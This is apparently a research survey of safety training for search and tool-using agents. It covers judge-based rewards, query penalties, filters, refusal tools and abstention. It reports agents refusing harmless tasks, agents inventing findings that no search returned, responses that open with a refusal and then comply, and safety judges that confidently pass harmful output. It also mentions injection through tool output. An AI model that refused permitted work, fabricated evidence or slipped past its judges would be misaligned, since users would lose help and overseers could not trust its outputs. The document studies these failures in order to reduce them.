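Lee and colleagues focus on missed harm. Their main judge, a commercial model called Jev, estimates the probability that a response is harmful. They first tested it on human-labelled responses and found that it confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones, giving each less than a 7% probability of harm. It did not confidently flag any harmless response as harmful. A second judge can repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Two other safety judges missed 15 and 16 of the same 30 responses. The one that missed 15 would have missed about three if its errors were independent of Jev's.

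They then used Jev as the reward in GRPO, and used two other judges, which were not part of the reward, to find harm that Jev had confidently passed. When the reward was the probability itself, this harm fell in all 11 runs, according to their main reference judge. In one Llama run, it fell from 1.5% to 0.5% of responses to harmful prompts. But in most runs it made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training more quickly removed the harm that Jev recognised.

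Turning the same probability into a yes-or-no reward had the opposite effect. In two Llama runs, the harm that Jev confidently passed rose from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. The success rate of harmful requests on an ordinary safety benchmark still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so the benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

The yes-or-no reward also gave GRPO little to learn from. In 92% of the groups of eight responses to a harmful prompt, every response earned the same reward, compared with 70–75% when the reward was a probability. Zhan and colleagues' reward falls between the two, because its safety label is yes-or-no but safe answers earn different rewards depending on their helpfulness score. Lee and colleagues tested neither PPO nor a reward with a few levels like this one, so it is unclear which of their results applies to it.

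Another failure, in which a response begins with a refusal and then supplies what the user asked for, is especially relevant to rewards for helpful refusals. When Lee and colleagues used an open safety judge, WildGuard, as the reward, one reference judge found that confidently passed harm rose from about 1% to 2% in one run. Most of the responses behind this rise followed that pattern, though the other reference judge labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. A good safe completion can also decline the harmful part and then continue with related information, so a judge has to examine what follows the refusal.

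Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the offline tests whenever the judge changes, using two reference judges during training, and having people read a sample of responses the judge confidently passes. In their audit of 200 responses, people marked 10 of the confidently passed responses as harmful. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. People found these cases difficult too, and the two annotators, working independently, never both labeled any of the 10 harmful.

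## Rewarding safe search queries

An agent can earn a high reward for safe final answers without searching. The flat reward is the same for every safe answer, so searching can't raise it but may lower it, if the results lead the agent to give an unsafe answer. The agent's best strategy is therefore to refuse immediately. When Zhan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with the flat reward alone, it searched on only 15.3% of RRB requests and 1.4% of StrongREJECT requests, while the answer-only agent searched on about 70% of each.

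Rewarding helpfulness gives the agent a reason to search again. Suppose it receives a reward of 1.0 for declining and explaining the law, or 1.5 for searching first and offering useful alternatives. Searching then yields a higher average reward as long as fewer than 22% of the resulting answers are unsafe. A dangerous query does not reduce the reward if the answer still passes the safety check. An agent trained with this reward searched on 41.9% of RRB requests.

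Because unsafe searches and harmful answers tend to occur together, Zhan and colleagues also score the queries themselves.

### The query-level reward

For a harmful request, the total reward in PPO training is

$$r_{\text{safety}}=0.5\Big(r_{\text{final}}+0.01\sum_{t=1}^{n}0.9^{\,t-1}\,v(q_t)\Big),$$

where $r_{\text{final}}$ is the reward for the final answer, $n$ is the number of queries (at most three) and $q_t$ is the $t$-th query. The value $v(q_t)$ is +1 if a judge model labels the query safe and −3.5 if it labels it unsafe. Each query counts 10% less than the one before. Trivia questions have no query term, so on those the agent still earns its reward only for the answer.

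The table applies the formula to rollouts that all end in the same safe answer, with a helpfulness score of 3.

| Queries before the answer | Sum of discounted query values | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5 |
| Safe, safe | 1.9 | 1.5095 |
| Unsafe, safe | −2.6 | 1.487 |
| Safe, unsafe | −2.15 | 1.4893 |
| Unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | −9.485 | 1.4526 |

Safe queries can't make up for an unsafe one. Even if the first two queries are safe and only the third is unsafe, the sum of the rewards is negative. Writing a query raises the agent's expected reward only if the chance that the judge will label it safe is above 78%.

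These amounts are much smaller than the reward for the answer. Making the first of two queries unsafe lowers the total by 0.0225, while one point of helpfulness adds 0.5, about 22 times as much. An unsafe query would therefore increase the total if it raised the average helpfulness score by 0.05 points without making the answer less safe.

### How the judge labels a query

GPT-OSS-20B, which also judges the answers, labels each query safe or unsafe from its text alone, without seeing the user's request or the earlier queries. It is instructed to label a query unsafe if it seeks step-by-step methods for wrongdoing, supplies for it or ways around controls. Queries about news, history, factual background or general safety advice usually count as safe. When in doubt, the judge must choose unsafe. For the money-laundering request, it would probably label a search for the legal penalties safe and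 a search for ways to hide the source of cash from a bank unsafe.

A judge that sees one query at a time can't detect a harmful task that the agent has split into harmless-looking queries. It also can't take into account a legitimate purpose behind a query. Zhan and colleagues compared the judge's ratings of answers with human ratings, but they report no such check for its query labels.

Zhan and colleagues give one example of the desired behaviour. A user asks for the most effective methods of discrimination. An agent trained without the query term searches for "common methods of discrimination" and concludes that racial discrimination in the workplace is an effective one. The agent trained with the term declines, suggests a more constructive direction, and searches for effective ways to combat discrimination. Its answer covers education and policy changes. Zhan and colleagues mark the first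 agent's query as unsafe, although a law student might well write the same query. The second agent also declined before it searched, and that order led to safer queries in the Oxford study.

### How a difference of 0.0225 can affect training

PPO can assign the query reward to the part of the rollout that led to it. The open-source training library verl computes PPO advantages token by token, skipping the retrieved passages, and each token's advantage depends only on rewards at that token or later. Zhan and colleagues put each query's reward on the token that closes the query, so the reward affects the query and the text before it, but not the text after it.

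If the critic predicts a further reward of 1.5 at every point in the rollout with an unsafe query followed by a safe one, Search-R1's advantage calculation gives every token up to the end of the unsafe query an advantage of −0.013. The tokens from there to the end of the safe query get +0.0045, and the answer tokens get zero. The update therefore discourages the unsafe query and slightly encourages the safe one.

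In practice, the final rewards vary by far more than 0.0225. If their standard deviation is 0.5 among otherwise similar rollouts, PPO needs about 1,000 rollouts of each kind before a gap of that size equals its standard error. The training set has 12,204 harmful requests, so PPO could learn the difference, but slowly.

The reward for the final answer should also discourage unsafe queries by itself, if those queries make answers worse. Suppose an unsafe query raises the chance of an unsafe answer by 10 percentage points. An unsafe answer earns 2.25 less than a safe answer with a score of 3, so the query lowers the agent's reward by 0.225 on average, which is ten times the gap that the query term creates.

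PPO has a setting that reduces how much later deviations from the critic's predictions affect earlier tokens, which could give the query's own reward more relative influence. With a reduction of 5% per token, a deviation 100 tokens later keeps only 0.6% of its weight. Search-R1, whose set-up Zhan and colleagues largely follow, does not use this reduction.

The verl code for GRPO, by contrast, adds up all the rewards in a rollout before comparing the total with the rest of the group, so it doesn't matter which token carried the query reward. Safe and unsafe queries in the same rollout get the same push up or down.

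The size of that push depends on the other rollouts. Suppose five rollouts all end in a safe answer with a score of 3. Four contain two safe queries, and one contains an unsafe query followed by a safe one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the rollout with the unsafe query gets an advantage of −2.0 and the others get +0.5. A group with one wrong answer and four correct ones would get the same advantages.

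Now suppose one of the four other answers scores only 2. Its rollout has an advantage of −2.0, while the rollout with the unsafe query has +0.41. The update then makes the unsafe query more likely, because the difference between the answers' scores is much larger than the difference between the queries' scores.

GDPO, a variant of GRPO included in verl, addresses this by normalising each kind of reward separately before adding them together. In the second example, the unsafe query would then count against its rollout as much as the poor answer counts against its own, unless the developer weighted the two rewards differently. GDPO still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it can't distinguish a safe query from an unsafe one in the same rollout. Zhan and colleagues used ordinary GRPO.

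### Training with and without the query term

The query term has a larger measured effect than we would expect from the arithmetic for PPO. In the latest revision of their paper, Zhan and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter agent had a harmful rate of 2.2% on RRB with the term and 8.9% without it. Its safe responses were also more helpful with the term.

Zhan and colleagues reported a smaller effect on RRB in the version they presented at a conference in March 2026. The table compares harmful rates in percent.

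| Reward for harmful requests | RRB, latest revision | RRB, conference version | StrongREJECT, conference version | WildTeaming, conference version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and query term | 2.2 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 15.6 |
| Helpfulness, no query term | 8.9 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Flat reward and query term | 2.6 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 10.1 |
| Flat reward, no query term | 3.0 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

It is unclear why the harmful rates changed, because the accuracy scores, search rates and ratings by Claude Sonnet 4 are the same in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the harmful rate of the agent with both rewards at 7.2% on RRB, 5.9% on StrongREJECT and 15.7% on WildTeaming, which is much closer to the conference figures. The query term reduced harm in both versions when the reward included helpfulness, but the reduction on RRB may be closer to 3.5 points than 6.7.

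Chance in training could also account for part of the gap, since two agents trained with the same reward could differ by a few points. Zhan and colleagues average their results over three runs, but they do the same for models they didn't train, so the runs may be repeated tests of one trained agent.

Adding the query term to the helpfulness reward raised exact match from 37.7% to 39.8% on HotpotQA and from 37.3% to 40.8% on Bamboogle, and left TriviaQA about the same. The term never applies to trivia questions, so any real gain would have to be indirect, perhaps because an agent that stops searching on harmful requests also searches less well on hard ordinary ones. The HotpotQA and Bamboogle test sets are small enough that the gains could easily be noise.

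### Less searching with one reward, more with another

Zhan and colleagues describe the query term as a way to encourage safe, informative searches. The search rates suggest that its main effect depends on the reward for the answer. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which each agent searched at least once.

| Training reward | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
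| Answer-only | 72.8 | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| Helpfulness, no query term | 41.9 | 27.9 | 31.5 |
| Helpfulness and query term | 21.8 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| Flat reward, no query term | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Flat reward and query term | 31.9 | 19.9 | 12.5 |

When the reward included helpfulness, the query term roughly halved the search rate on RRB and cut it by more than 80% on StrongREJECT. A query is worthwhile only if it has at least a 78% chance of being labeled safe, and many queries about harmful requests probably fall short of that. The agent's answers still became more helpful, even though it answered more than 95% of StrongREJECT requests without searching. Most of its useful alternatives must therefore have come from what the model already knew, and much of the improvement in safety may have come from searching less.

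With the flat reward, the same term made the agent search more. An agent that refuses everything already earns 2.0 on nearly every harmful request, so it can only earn more by writing safe queries before refusing. Two safe queries raise the reward to 2.0095. The final rewards also vary much less than when helpfulness is included, which makes a small bonus easier for PPO to learn from.

The extra searching came with slightly more harm. In the conference version, adding the query term to the flat reward raised the harmful rate on all three test sets, by 1.0 point on RRB, 3.6 on StrongREJECT and 4.2 on WildTeaming. In the latest revision, the rate rose from 0.2% to 1.6% on StrongREJECT and from 0.3% to 1.9% on WildTeaming, but fell from 3.0% to 2.6% on RRB. Zhan and colleagues explain the increases as a trade-off for richer answers, since the term also made the safe responses more helpful. A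 safe query can still return material that the agent misuses, so rewarding safe queries may increase harm if the agent would otherwise have refused without searching.

In the conference version, the flat reward without the query term produced the lowest harmful rate on every test set, so a developer who cared only about harmful answers would have little reason to add the term. The argument for combining it with a helpfulness reward is that the resulting agent's safe responses were more helpful, averaging 2.76 on RRB, compared with 2.04 for the agent trained with the flat reward alone.

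Shen and colleagues also found that the method reduced searching when they repeated it with Qwen2.5-7B. Across the three test sets, the answer-only agent averaged 4.98 steps per request, compared with 3.17 with this method and 2.95 with COMPASS, Shen and colleagues' own method. Both methods reduced the number of unsafe queries.

The repeat agent seems to have searched much more often than the original. It averaged 2.92 steps on StrongREJECT, which would be surprising for an agent that answered 95% of requests immediately. The comparison is rough because Shen and colleagues may count steps differently. But more searching would fit the repeat agent's higher harmful rate of 17.9% on StrongREJECT.

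### Changing the weight

Zhan and colleagues also trained agents with weights other than 0.01. Every positive weight gave a lower average harmful rate and more helpful safe responses than a weight of zero. The results did not depend strongly on which positive weight was used. Accuracy on ordinary questions became more variable as the weight rose, which they take as a sign that a very large weight could make training less stable.

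Several agents trained with the term did better than the one trained without it, so the benefit is less likely to have come from one lucky agent. But if the agent with a weight of zero happened to turn out badly, every positive weight would look good by comparison. Training several agents at zero and several at 0.01 would settle this.

The weak dependence on the weight is also hard to explain if the term works mainly through the size of the reward, because a larger weight should then discourage unsafe queries more strongly. Perhaps even a small weight makes the agent avoid most unsafe queries, so a larger one has little left to change. Zhan and colleagues did not vary the −3.5 penalty or the discount separately, so it is unknown whether either matters.

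### Blocking searches instead of training

A developer can also filter the agent's searches while it runs, without changing the agent itself. Query blocking skips any search whose query a judge labels unsafe, and document filtering removes unsafe documents from the results.

Blocking searches and filtering documents did little for Zhan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter answer-only agent, as with the 7-billion-parameter one. Blocking lowered the harmful rate on StrongREJECT from 63.5% to 55.3%, but the rate fell by less than one point on RRB and rose slightly on WildTeaming. Document filtering lowered the rate by at most 1.9 points on each test set. Blocking a search also leaves the harmful query in the agent's context, where it can still lead the agent to comply from memory. Training the agent to write a different query avoids this.

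Filters worked better in Shen and colleagues' tests, which used the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The table shows harmful rates for their answer-only agents with and without filters, and for agents trained with Zhan and colleagues' method.

| Agent | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, answer-only | 44.4 | 41.9 | 87.0 | 57.8 |
| With query blocking | 36.3 | 34.2 | 63.2 | 44.6 |
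| With document filtering | 36.6 | 38.3 | 73.9 | 49.6 |
| Safety-trained, no filter | 18.7 | 17.9 | 23.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama 8B, answer-only | 49.1 | 22.5 | 60.2 | 43.9 |
| With query blocking | 14.0 | 5.4 | 56.6 | 25.4 |
| With document filtering | 11.5 | 8.9 | 45.4 | 22.0 |
| Safety-trained, no filter | 18.6 | 19.8 | 35.9 | 24.8 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that filters provide only partial protection. That is true of Qwen, which was more than twice as harmful with either filter as after safety training. For Llama, however, document filtering gave a lower average harmful rate than safety training, and query blocking came within a point of safety training. Both filters did better than safety training on the plainly worded requests in RRB and StrongREJECT, but worse on the disguised requests in WildTeaming.

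On plain requests, most of the harm that search training added to Llama seems to have depended on running unsafe searches. Blocking unsafe queries brought its harmful rate on RRB down to 14.0%, slightly below that of the untrained agent without a filter. Qwen stayed harmful when the filter blocked those searches, so its harm came more from how it responded to the request.

The filters had little effect on accuracy. For the untrained agents, average exact match changed by between +0.3 and -1.4 points. The filters' effect on helpfulness was mixed. Query blocking lowered the answer-only Qwen agent's score on RRB from 2.28 to 2.06 but raised it on the other two test sets.

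The main practical drawback of filtering was that it slowed the agent, which took up to 11.6 times as long to work through RRB in Shen and colleagues' tests. Their judge was far larger than the agent and had to check queries or documents during every search, so a smaller judge would probably be faster, though perhaps less accurate. With a query-level reward, the judge runs only during training, so it adds no delay once the agent is in use. A developer could combine the two approaches, but neither team tested a filter on an agent that had already had safety training.

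## Refusing or correcting course in the middle of a rollout

In the Search-R1 format, an agent can write either a query or an answer at each step, so a refusal has to take the form of an answer. This works well enough when the request is plainly harmful, but *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that the reason to hold back may appear only after an agent has used a tool. For example, a question about a chemical may look like homework until the search results describe how people misuse it.

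Researchers have tried giving agents a separate refusal action, and training them on the step where a rollout goes wrong. Most of the work on refusal actions concerns agents that operate other software, such as file systems or payment services. For search agents, researchers have developed COMPASS, which corrects individual steps, and several methods that reward an agent for admitting that it can't find an answer.

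### A refusal tool

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a Microsoft Research method for general tool-using agents. They did not test it on search agents. At each turn, the model writes a plan and may then write a safety check covering possible harm, irreversible effects and risks in the latest tool output. It then calls an ordinary tool, gives an answer, or calls a refusal tool, which ends the rollout and records a reason. The model chooses whether to write the check, and training shapes that choice along with the rest of its behaviour.

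MOSAIC uses GRPO with four rollouts per task. A judge model, GPT-4o, compares each pair of rollouts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A rollout earns 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie, so it can earn up to 3. The reward also includes up to 2 points for correct format and a deduction for turns longer than 400 tokens. Agarwal and colleagues argue that comparing whole rollouts rewards an agent for refusing at once rather than after several unsafe steps, a difference that a single score can miss.

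Unlike Zhan and colleagues' fixed penalty for unsafe answers, comparisons give GRPO something to learn from even when every rollout is unsafe, because the judge can still prefer the least harmful one. However, the points only rank the rollouts within a group, and they add up to 6 whether all four are good or all four are dangerous.

This can reward a needless refusal, as in one of the published examples. A user asks for a summary of research on sound frequencies used in therapy. One rollout finds a research file and summarises it, earning 2.5 points. Another refuses because the topic requires professional expertise, and earns 2. The other two answer from general knowledge and earn 1 and 0.5. On these points alone, GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of +0.63, although the request is harmless and, under the judge's instructions, the agent should not refuse harmless tasks.

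The table shows results before and after training. The first three measures come from AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones, and the last comes from ordinary tasks in Agent Security Bench. The harm score is an average over all harmful tasks, including those the agent refused.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused (%) | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
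|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87 | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13 → 15 | 90 → 84 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 → 89 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13 → 23 | 44 → 85 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43 → 19 | 78 → 91 |

After training, all three models refused 87–89% of harmful tasks and had harm scores of 0.08 or 0.09. Training made Qwen2.5 safer, but Phi-4 had started out more cautious and became somewhat less safe. Phi-4 also became much more useful, since it had been refusing 43% of harmless tasks before training.

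Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the explicit safety check is necessary, but their results are mixed. Without it, Qwen2.5 refused only 59% of harmful tasks. However, the trained Qwen3 model wrote a check on just 0.1% of turns and still refused 89%. Leaving out the check also reduced how often malicious instructions hidden in tool output succeeded against Qwen2.5, from 33% to 24%. The evidence for comparing pairs of rollouts is more consistent. When the judge assessed each rollout separately, Qwen2.5 refused 79% of harmful tasks and its harm score was 0.14.

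When GPT-4o and GPT-5 were given the refusal tool and the safety instructions without any training, their recorded refusal rates on harmful tasks rose from zero to 92% and 91%, respectively. The zeros probably reflect the lack of a refusal tool in the original set-up, because GPT-5's harm score was only 0.11 even in that set-up. Both models also began refusing harmless tasks, at rates of 19% and 24%. A developer can therefore get much of the effect by providing the tool and explaining when to use it, but still has to deal with needless refusals.

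MOSAIC's judge would need different instructions for a search agent. Its current instructions require the agent to refuse any harmful task immediately and don't allow it to complete the task in a safer way. That makes sense for a request to post a fake political video. But for a question about money laundering, the judge would penalise an agent that declines to explain the method and then looks up the legal consequences, which is the behaviour Zhan and colleagues want to encourage.

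### Asking the user, and scoring each part of an action

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues at Ant Group (2025) train tool-using agents to carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones, and verify sensitive ones by asking the user to confirm them. The agents must also ask for confirmation when a tool's output calls for a sensitive action. Training takes place in a simulated environment that returns a random yes or no to each confirmation request.

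The reward follows a simple rule for each type of request. For a malicious request, the agent earns credit only if it calls no tool and a classifier recognises its response as a refusal. Sha and colleagues added the classifier because, when they penalised only tool calls, the model still tried to use tools without the usual tags. For a sensitive request, the agent must ask for confirmation and then obey the reply. For a benign request, it earns credit for calling a tool in the correct format without asking first, even if the call doesn't accomplish the task.

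Verification can prevent an agent from deleting a user's files by mistake. It offers little protection against a user who wants harmful information, because that user will say yes. A search agent could ask about the purpose of a request instead, but it could not check the answer.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su et al., 2026) replaces these all-or-nothing rules with separate scores for the agent's tool choice, tool arguments, response safety and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 writes a list of yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether the agent called a required tool. Programs check nearly all of these criteria, and a judge model is needed only to recognise refusals. The reward is a weighted average of the four scores, and training uses GRPO with eight rollouts per task.

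They compared RUBAS with a version of the rule-based reward that leaves out the request for confirmation. They also used the RUBAS scores for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. Each cell in the table gives the average risk score over four safety tests (lower is better), then accuracy on ordinary tool calls, both as percentages.

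| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 / 83.7 | 54.8 / 85.3 | 37.1 / 68.4 |
| Rule-based reward | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.4 / 81.2 | 24.6 / 0.0 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 / 79.5 | 24.8 / 82.5 | 28.2 / 71.0 |
| DPO on RUBAS scores | 37.6 / 60.7 | 11.8 / 0.2 | 6.9 / 0.0 |

The detailed reward clearly helped Qwen3-8B but made much less difference to Qwen3-14B. With GLM, its main advantage was that the agent still worked. The agents with the lowest risk scores in the table had lost the ability to call tools, so a safety score is hard to interpret without a measure of usefulness.

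None of these tests involved search agents, and the four scores would not transfer directly to one. A search agent usually has a single tool, so most of the risk is in its argument, the query. Yet when Loye and colleagues removed the argument score from Qwen3-8B's reward, the agent became 6.2 points safer and 3.8 points less accurate. The argument score covers correctness as well as safety, so it may mainly have encouraged the agent to complete tasks. Removing the response score reduced safety the most, by 12 points. RUBAS also adds the four scores together before the update, so GRPO still can't identify which step went wrong.

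An agent that meets a risk may be able to finish the task by a safer route instead of refusing. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained an agent that operates a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. It learned by imitation from 2,199 ordinary tasks, 460 examples of avoiding a hazard and finishing the task, and 81 refusals. With all three kinds of example, it avoided 66.3% of attacks and completed 49.7% of ordinary tasks. Without the refusals, it avoided only 13.0% of attacks. With more refusals in place of the examples of safe continuation, it avoided about the same share of attacks but completed only 43.2% of ordinary tasks.

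Further training with GRPO, which rewarded only task completion, lowered the agent's attack avoidance by two points, to 64.3%. Reinforcement learning without a safety term therefore doesn't always undo earlier safety training, although this measure also counts an attack as avoided when it failed because the agent was incompetent.

### Finding the step where a rollout goes wrong

COMPASS gives the agent no new action. It corrects the steps the agent already takes, which are writing a query, extracting evidence from the results and giving an answer. Shen and colleagues start by using an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent to explore many possible rollouts for each harmful request. These form a tree, in which each branch is a different next step. The method explores the tree by Monte Carlo tree search, choosing the branch with the highest value of

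$$Q(x,s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $x$ is the request, $s$ is the history so far and $a$ is a possible next step. $Q$ is a larger model's (DeepSeek-V3.2's) estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the step is to lead to harm while looking innocent. $N(s)$ counts visits to the current point in the tree, $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the branch, and $c$ is 1.8. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. If the search has reached a point 20 times, a branch with $Q=0.8$ and 10 visits scores 1.79, while one with $Q=0.4$ and 2 visits scores 2.60, so the search tries the second branch next even though it looks less dangerous.

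When a path ends in an answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores how harmful the answer is. COMPASS passes that score back to every earlier step on the path, so each step's risk is the average score of the answers it led to. If the final answer scores at least 0.7, COMPASS selects for correction the earliest step whose risk is also at least 0.7, the step after it, and the final answer. For some paths that ended harmlessly, it also selects one step that DeepSeek had rated as risky.

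The original Qwen model then rewrites each selected step. It replaces a risky query with a constructive one, reports no relevant evidence if the retrieved text is dangerous, or turns a harmful answer into a refusal that offers a safer direction. In one example, a user wants a statement that homeless people are lazy, and the rewrite changes the agent's second query from common stereotypes of homelessness to its causes. A judge that saw only the original query would probably label it safe. COMPASS can flag it because the evaluator also sees the request and the earlier steps, though the same sensitivity could discourage legitimate searches.

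The label for the earliest risky step is approximate. If the search has explored just one complete path through a step, the step gets that path's score even if the step itself was harmless. The evaluator's estimates are also imperfect. Shen and colleagues rescored 208 steps with Qwen3-Max, whose ratings matched about three-quarters of DeepSeek's high-risk ratings. Five safety researchers rated another 48 steps, and their consensus on whether a step was high-risk matched DeepSeek's rating in 85% of cases.

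### Training on the corrected steps

The agent first learns the workflow by imitating examples. It then trains on pairs of safe and unsafe steps with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid \tilde{s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{safe}}\mid \tilde{s})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{unsafe}}\mid \tilde{s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{unsafe}}\mid \tilde{s})}\right)\right].$$

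The context $\tilde{s}$ contains the request and everything before the selected step. As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the model starts identical to the reference model, both ratios start at 1 and the loss starts at 0.69. The loss falls as the safe step becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. With $\beta=0.1$, making the safe step three times as likely and the unsafe step a third as likely lowers the loss to 0.59.

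This is DPO applied to single steps. It is preference training rather than online reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of generating new rollouts to be scored as it improves. The two steps in a pair share the same history, so the loss compares only what the agent does next. It doesn't penalise harmless earlier steps for what followed, whereas GRPO would.

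In another published example, a user asks which over-the-counter medicines can produce a high. The untrained agent looks up the ingredients and then the brands, and names them. The COMPASS agent's first query, for commonly misused medicines, is little better. But it then searches for the health risks and legal implications, declines to answer, and suggests professional help.

Shen and colleagues tested several simpler versions of the method on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the average harmful rate over three sets of harmful requests and the average exact match over three sets of ordinary questions.

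| Training | Harmful rate (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 52.1 | 28.4 |
| Imitation of the safe steps only | 12.7 | 25.5 |
| Preference pairs for the final step only | 26.3 | 30.4 |
| Step-level pairs from unguided sampling | 28.1 | 34.3 |
| Step-level pairs from tree search without the $Q$ estimate | 21.3 | 31.3 |
| Full COMPASS | 18.0 | 35.3 |

Shen and colleagues write that COMPASS consistently outperforms the imitation and final-step versions, but imitation alone produced the lowest harmful rate. On the plain requests in StrongREJECT, its harmful rate was 3.5%, against 16.6% for COMPASS, and its safe responses were about as helpful on average. Preference training raised accuracy by almost 10 points. A developer who cared mainly about refusing plain harmful requests might reasonably choose imitation alone, which is simpler.

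The case for training on intermediate steps is stronger. COMPASS had a lower harmful rate than the final-step version on all three test sets, and it averaged 2.9 steps on harmful requests instead of 4.0. On one test set, the final-step version was slightly less harmful than COMPASS when it searched. Shen and colleagues suggest that it had learned to refuse at the end of a long rollout, whereas COMPASS more often avoided the risky earlier steps.

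Replacing guided exploration with unguided sampling made the harmful rate 10 points higher, mostly because the agent did worse on the disguised requests in WildTeaming. Pairs that Qwen had generated and corrected also lowered Llama 3.1-8B's average harmful rate from 27.3% to 14.6%, so a developer may not need to repeat the exploration for every model.

COMPASS took 22.2 GPU hours, of which exploration accounted for 15.7. Without the $Q$ estimate, exploration alone took 23.8 hours. Zhan and colleagues' method took 174.6 hours, and much of the difference comes from COMPASS using a smaller training set and not having to generate new rollouts throughout training. The GPU figures may leave out the compute used by DeepSeek-V3.2, since the team describes saving on calls to an outside service.

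COMPASS's success is somewhat surprising, given how badly DPO performed in the RUBAS experiments. Loye and colleagues attribute DPO's failures to fixed preference pairs that no longer matched the model's behaviour as it changed. COMPASS has the same weakness in principle, but it corrects single steps rather than whole responses, and four-fifths of its training data is ordinary, while 85% of the RUBAS tasks were harmful. Either difference could explain why COMPASS agents kept their search ability.

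### Agents that don't know when to stop searching

Agents may also need to abstain, which means stopping because they can't find the answer rather than to avoid harm. Training that rewards only the final answer discourages abstention, because exact match scores "I don't know" no higher than a wrong guess.

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) measured how Search-R1 training affects abstention by deleting the passages needed to answer a set of questions. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of the questions when its prompt allowed it to. After 100 steps or fewer, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% across three training runs.

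In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) went further and had the search tool itself decline to return passages. They removed the relevant passages from a Wikipedia index, then compared an ordinary search tool, which returned irrelevant passages, with one that reported finding no reliable results. The table shows how often each agent abstained.

| Agent | Natural Questions, usual results | Natural Questions, tool declines | HotpotQA, usual results | HotpotQA, tool declines |
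|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 90.7% | 12.3% | 97.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 34.2% | 40.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Search-R1 searched more in response, then answered more than 90% of the questions wrongly. In 72% of those cases, its reasoning included a supposed finding that no search had returned. The two newest Claude models also rarely abstained, but with more justification, since they answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory. Explicitly suggesting "unknown" as an answer raised Search-R1's abstention rate to only 4–5%.

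Inventing findings when a tool returns nothing may help explain why blocking unsafe queries did so little to make Zhan and colleagues' answer-only agents safer. An agent that does this can also write a harmful answer when a filter has blocked its search. This connection is a plausible guess, because Chandradevan and colleagues tested only factual questions.

### Paying an agent to abstain

The obvious remedy is to make a wrong answer cost something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. An agent with a probability $p$ of being right then gains from answering only if

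$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, it should answer when it has a better than even chance. With $\lambda=0.1$, a 9% chance is enough.

Standard GRPO undermines this calculation. Yang, Zeng and Li show that dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$ whenever a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. If one rollout in five abstains and the rest are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.0 and each wrong answer gets −0.5, whatever the penalty. In their experiments with $\lambda=0.1$, abstention on answerable questions rose to 61–79% within 50 steps. They fix this by subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

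Fixed rewards for abstaining can cause the same problem. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses one for a reasoning model that can abstain at any token, and treats its size as a control on how often the model abstains. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried a fixed reward with search agents. When training began directly from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions. GRPO's scaling probably contributed. Early in training, most attempts at hard questions fail, and in a group with no correct answers, an abstention worth 0.05 gets as large an advantage as one worth 0.5.

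Their own method, AWA-RL, sets a different reward for each question $q$:

$$r_{\text{abstain}}(q)=1-\max(p_q,\,0.05)^{\gamma}-P.$$

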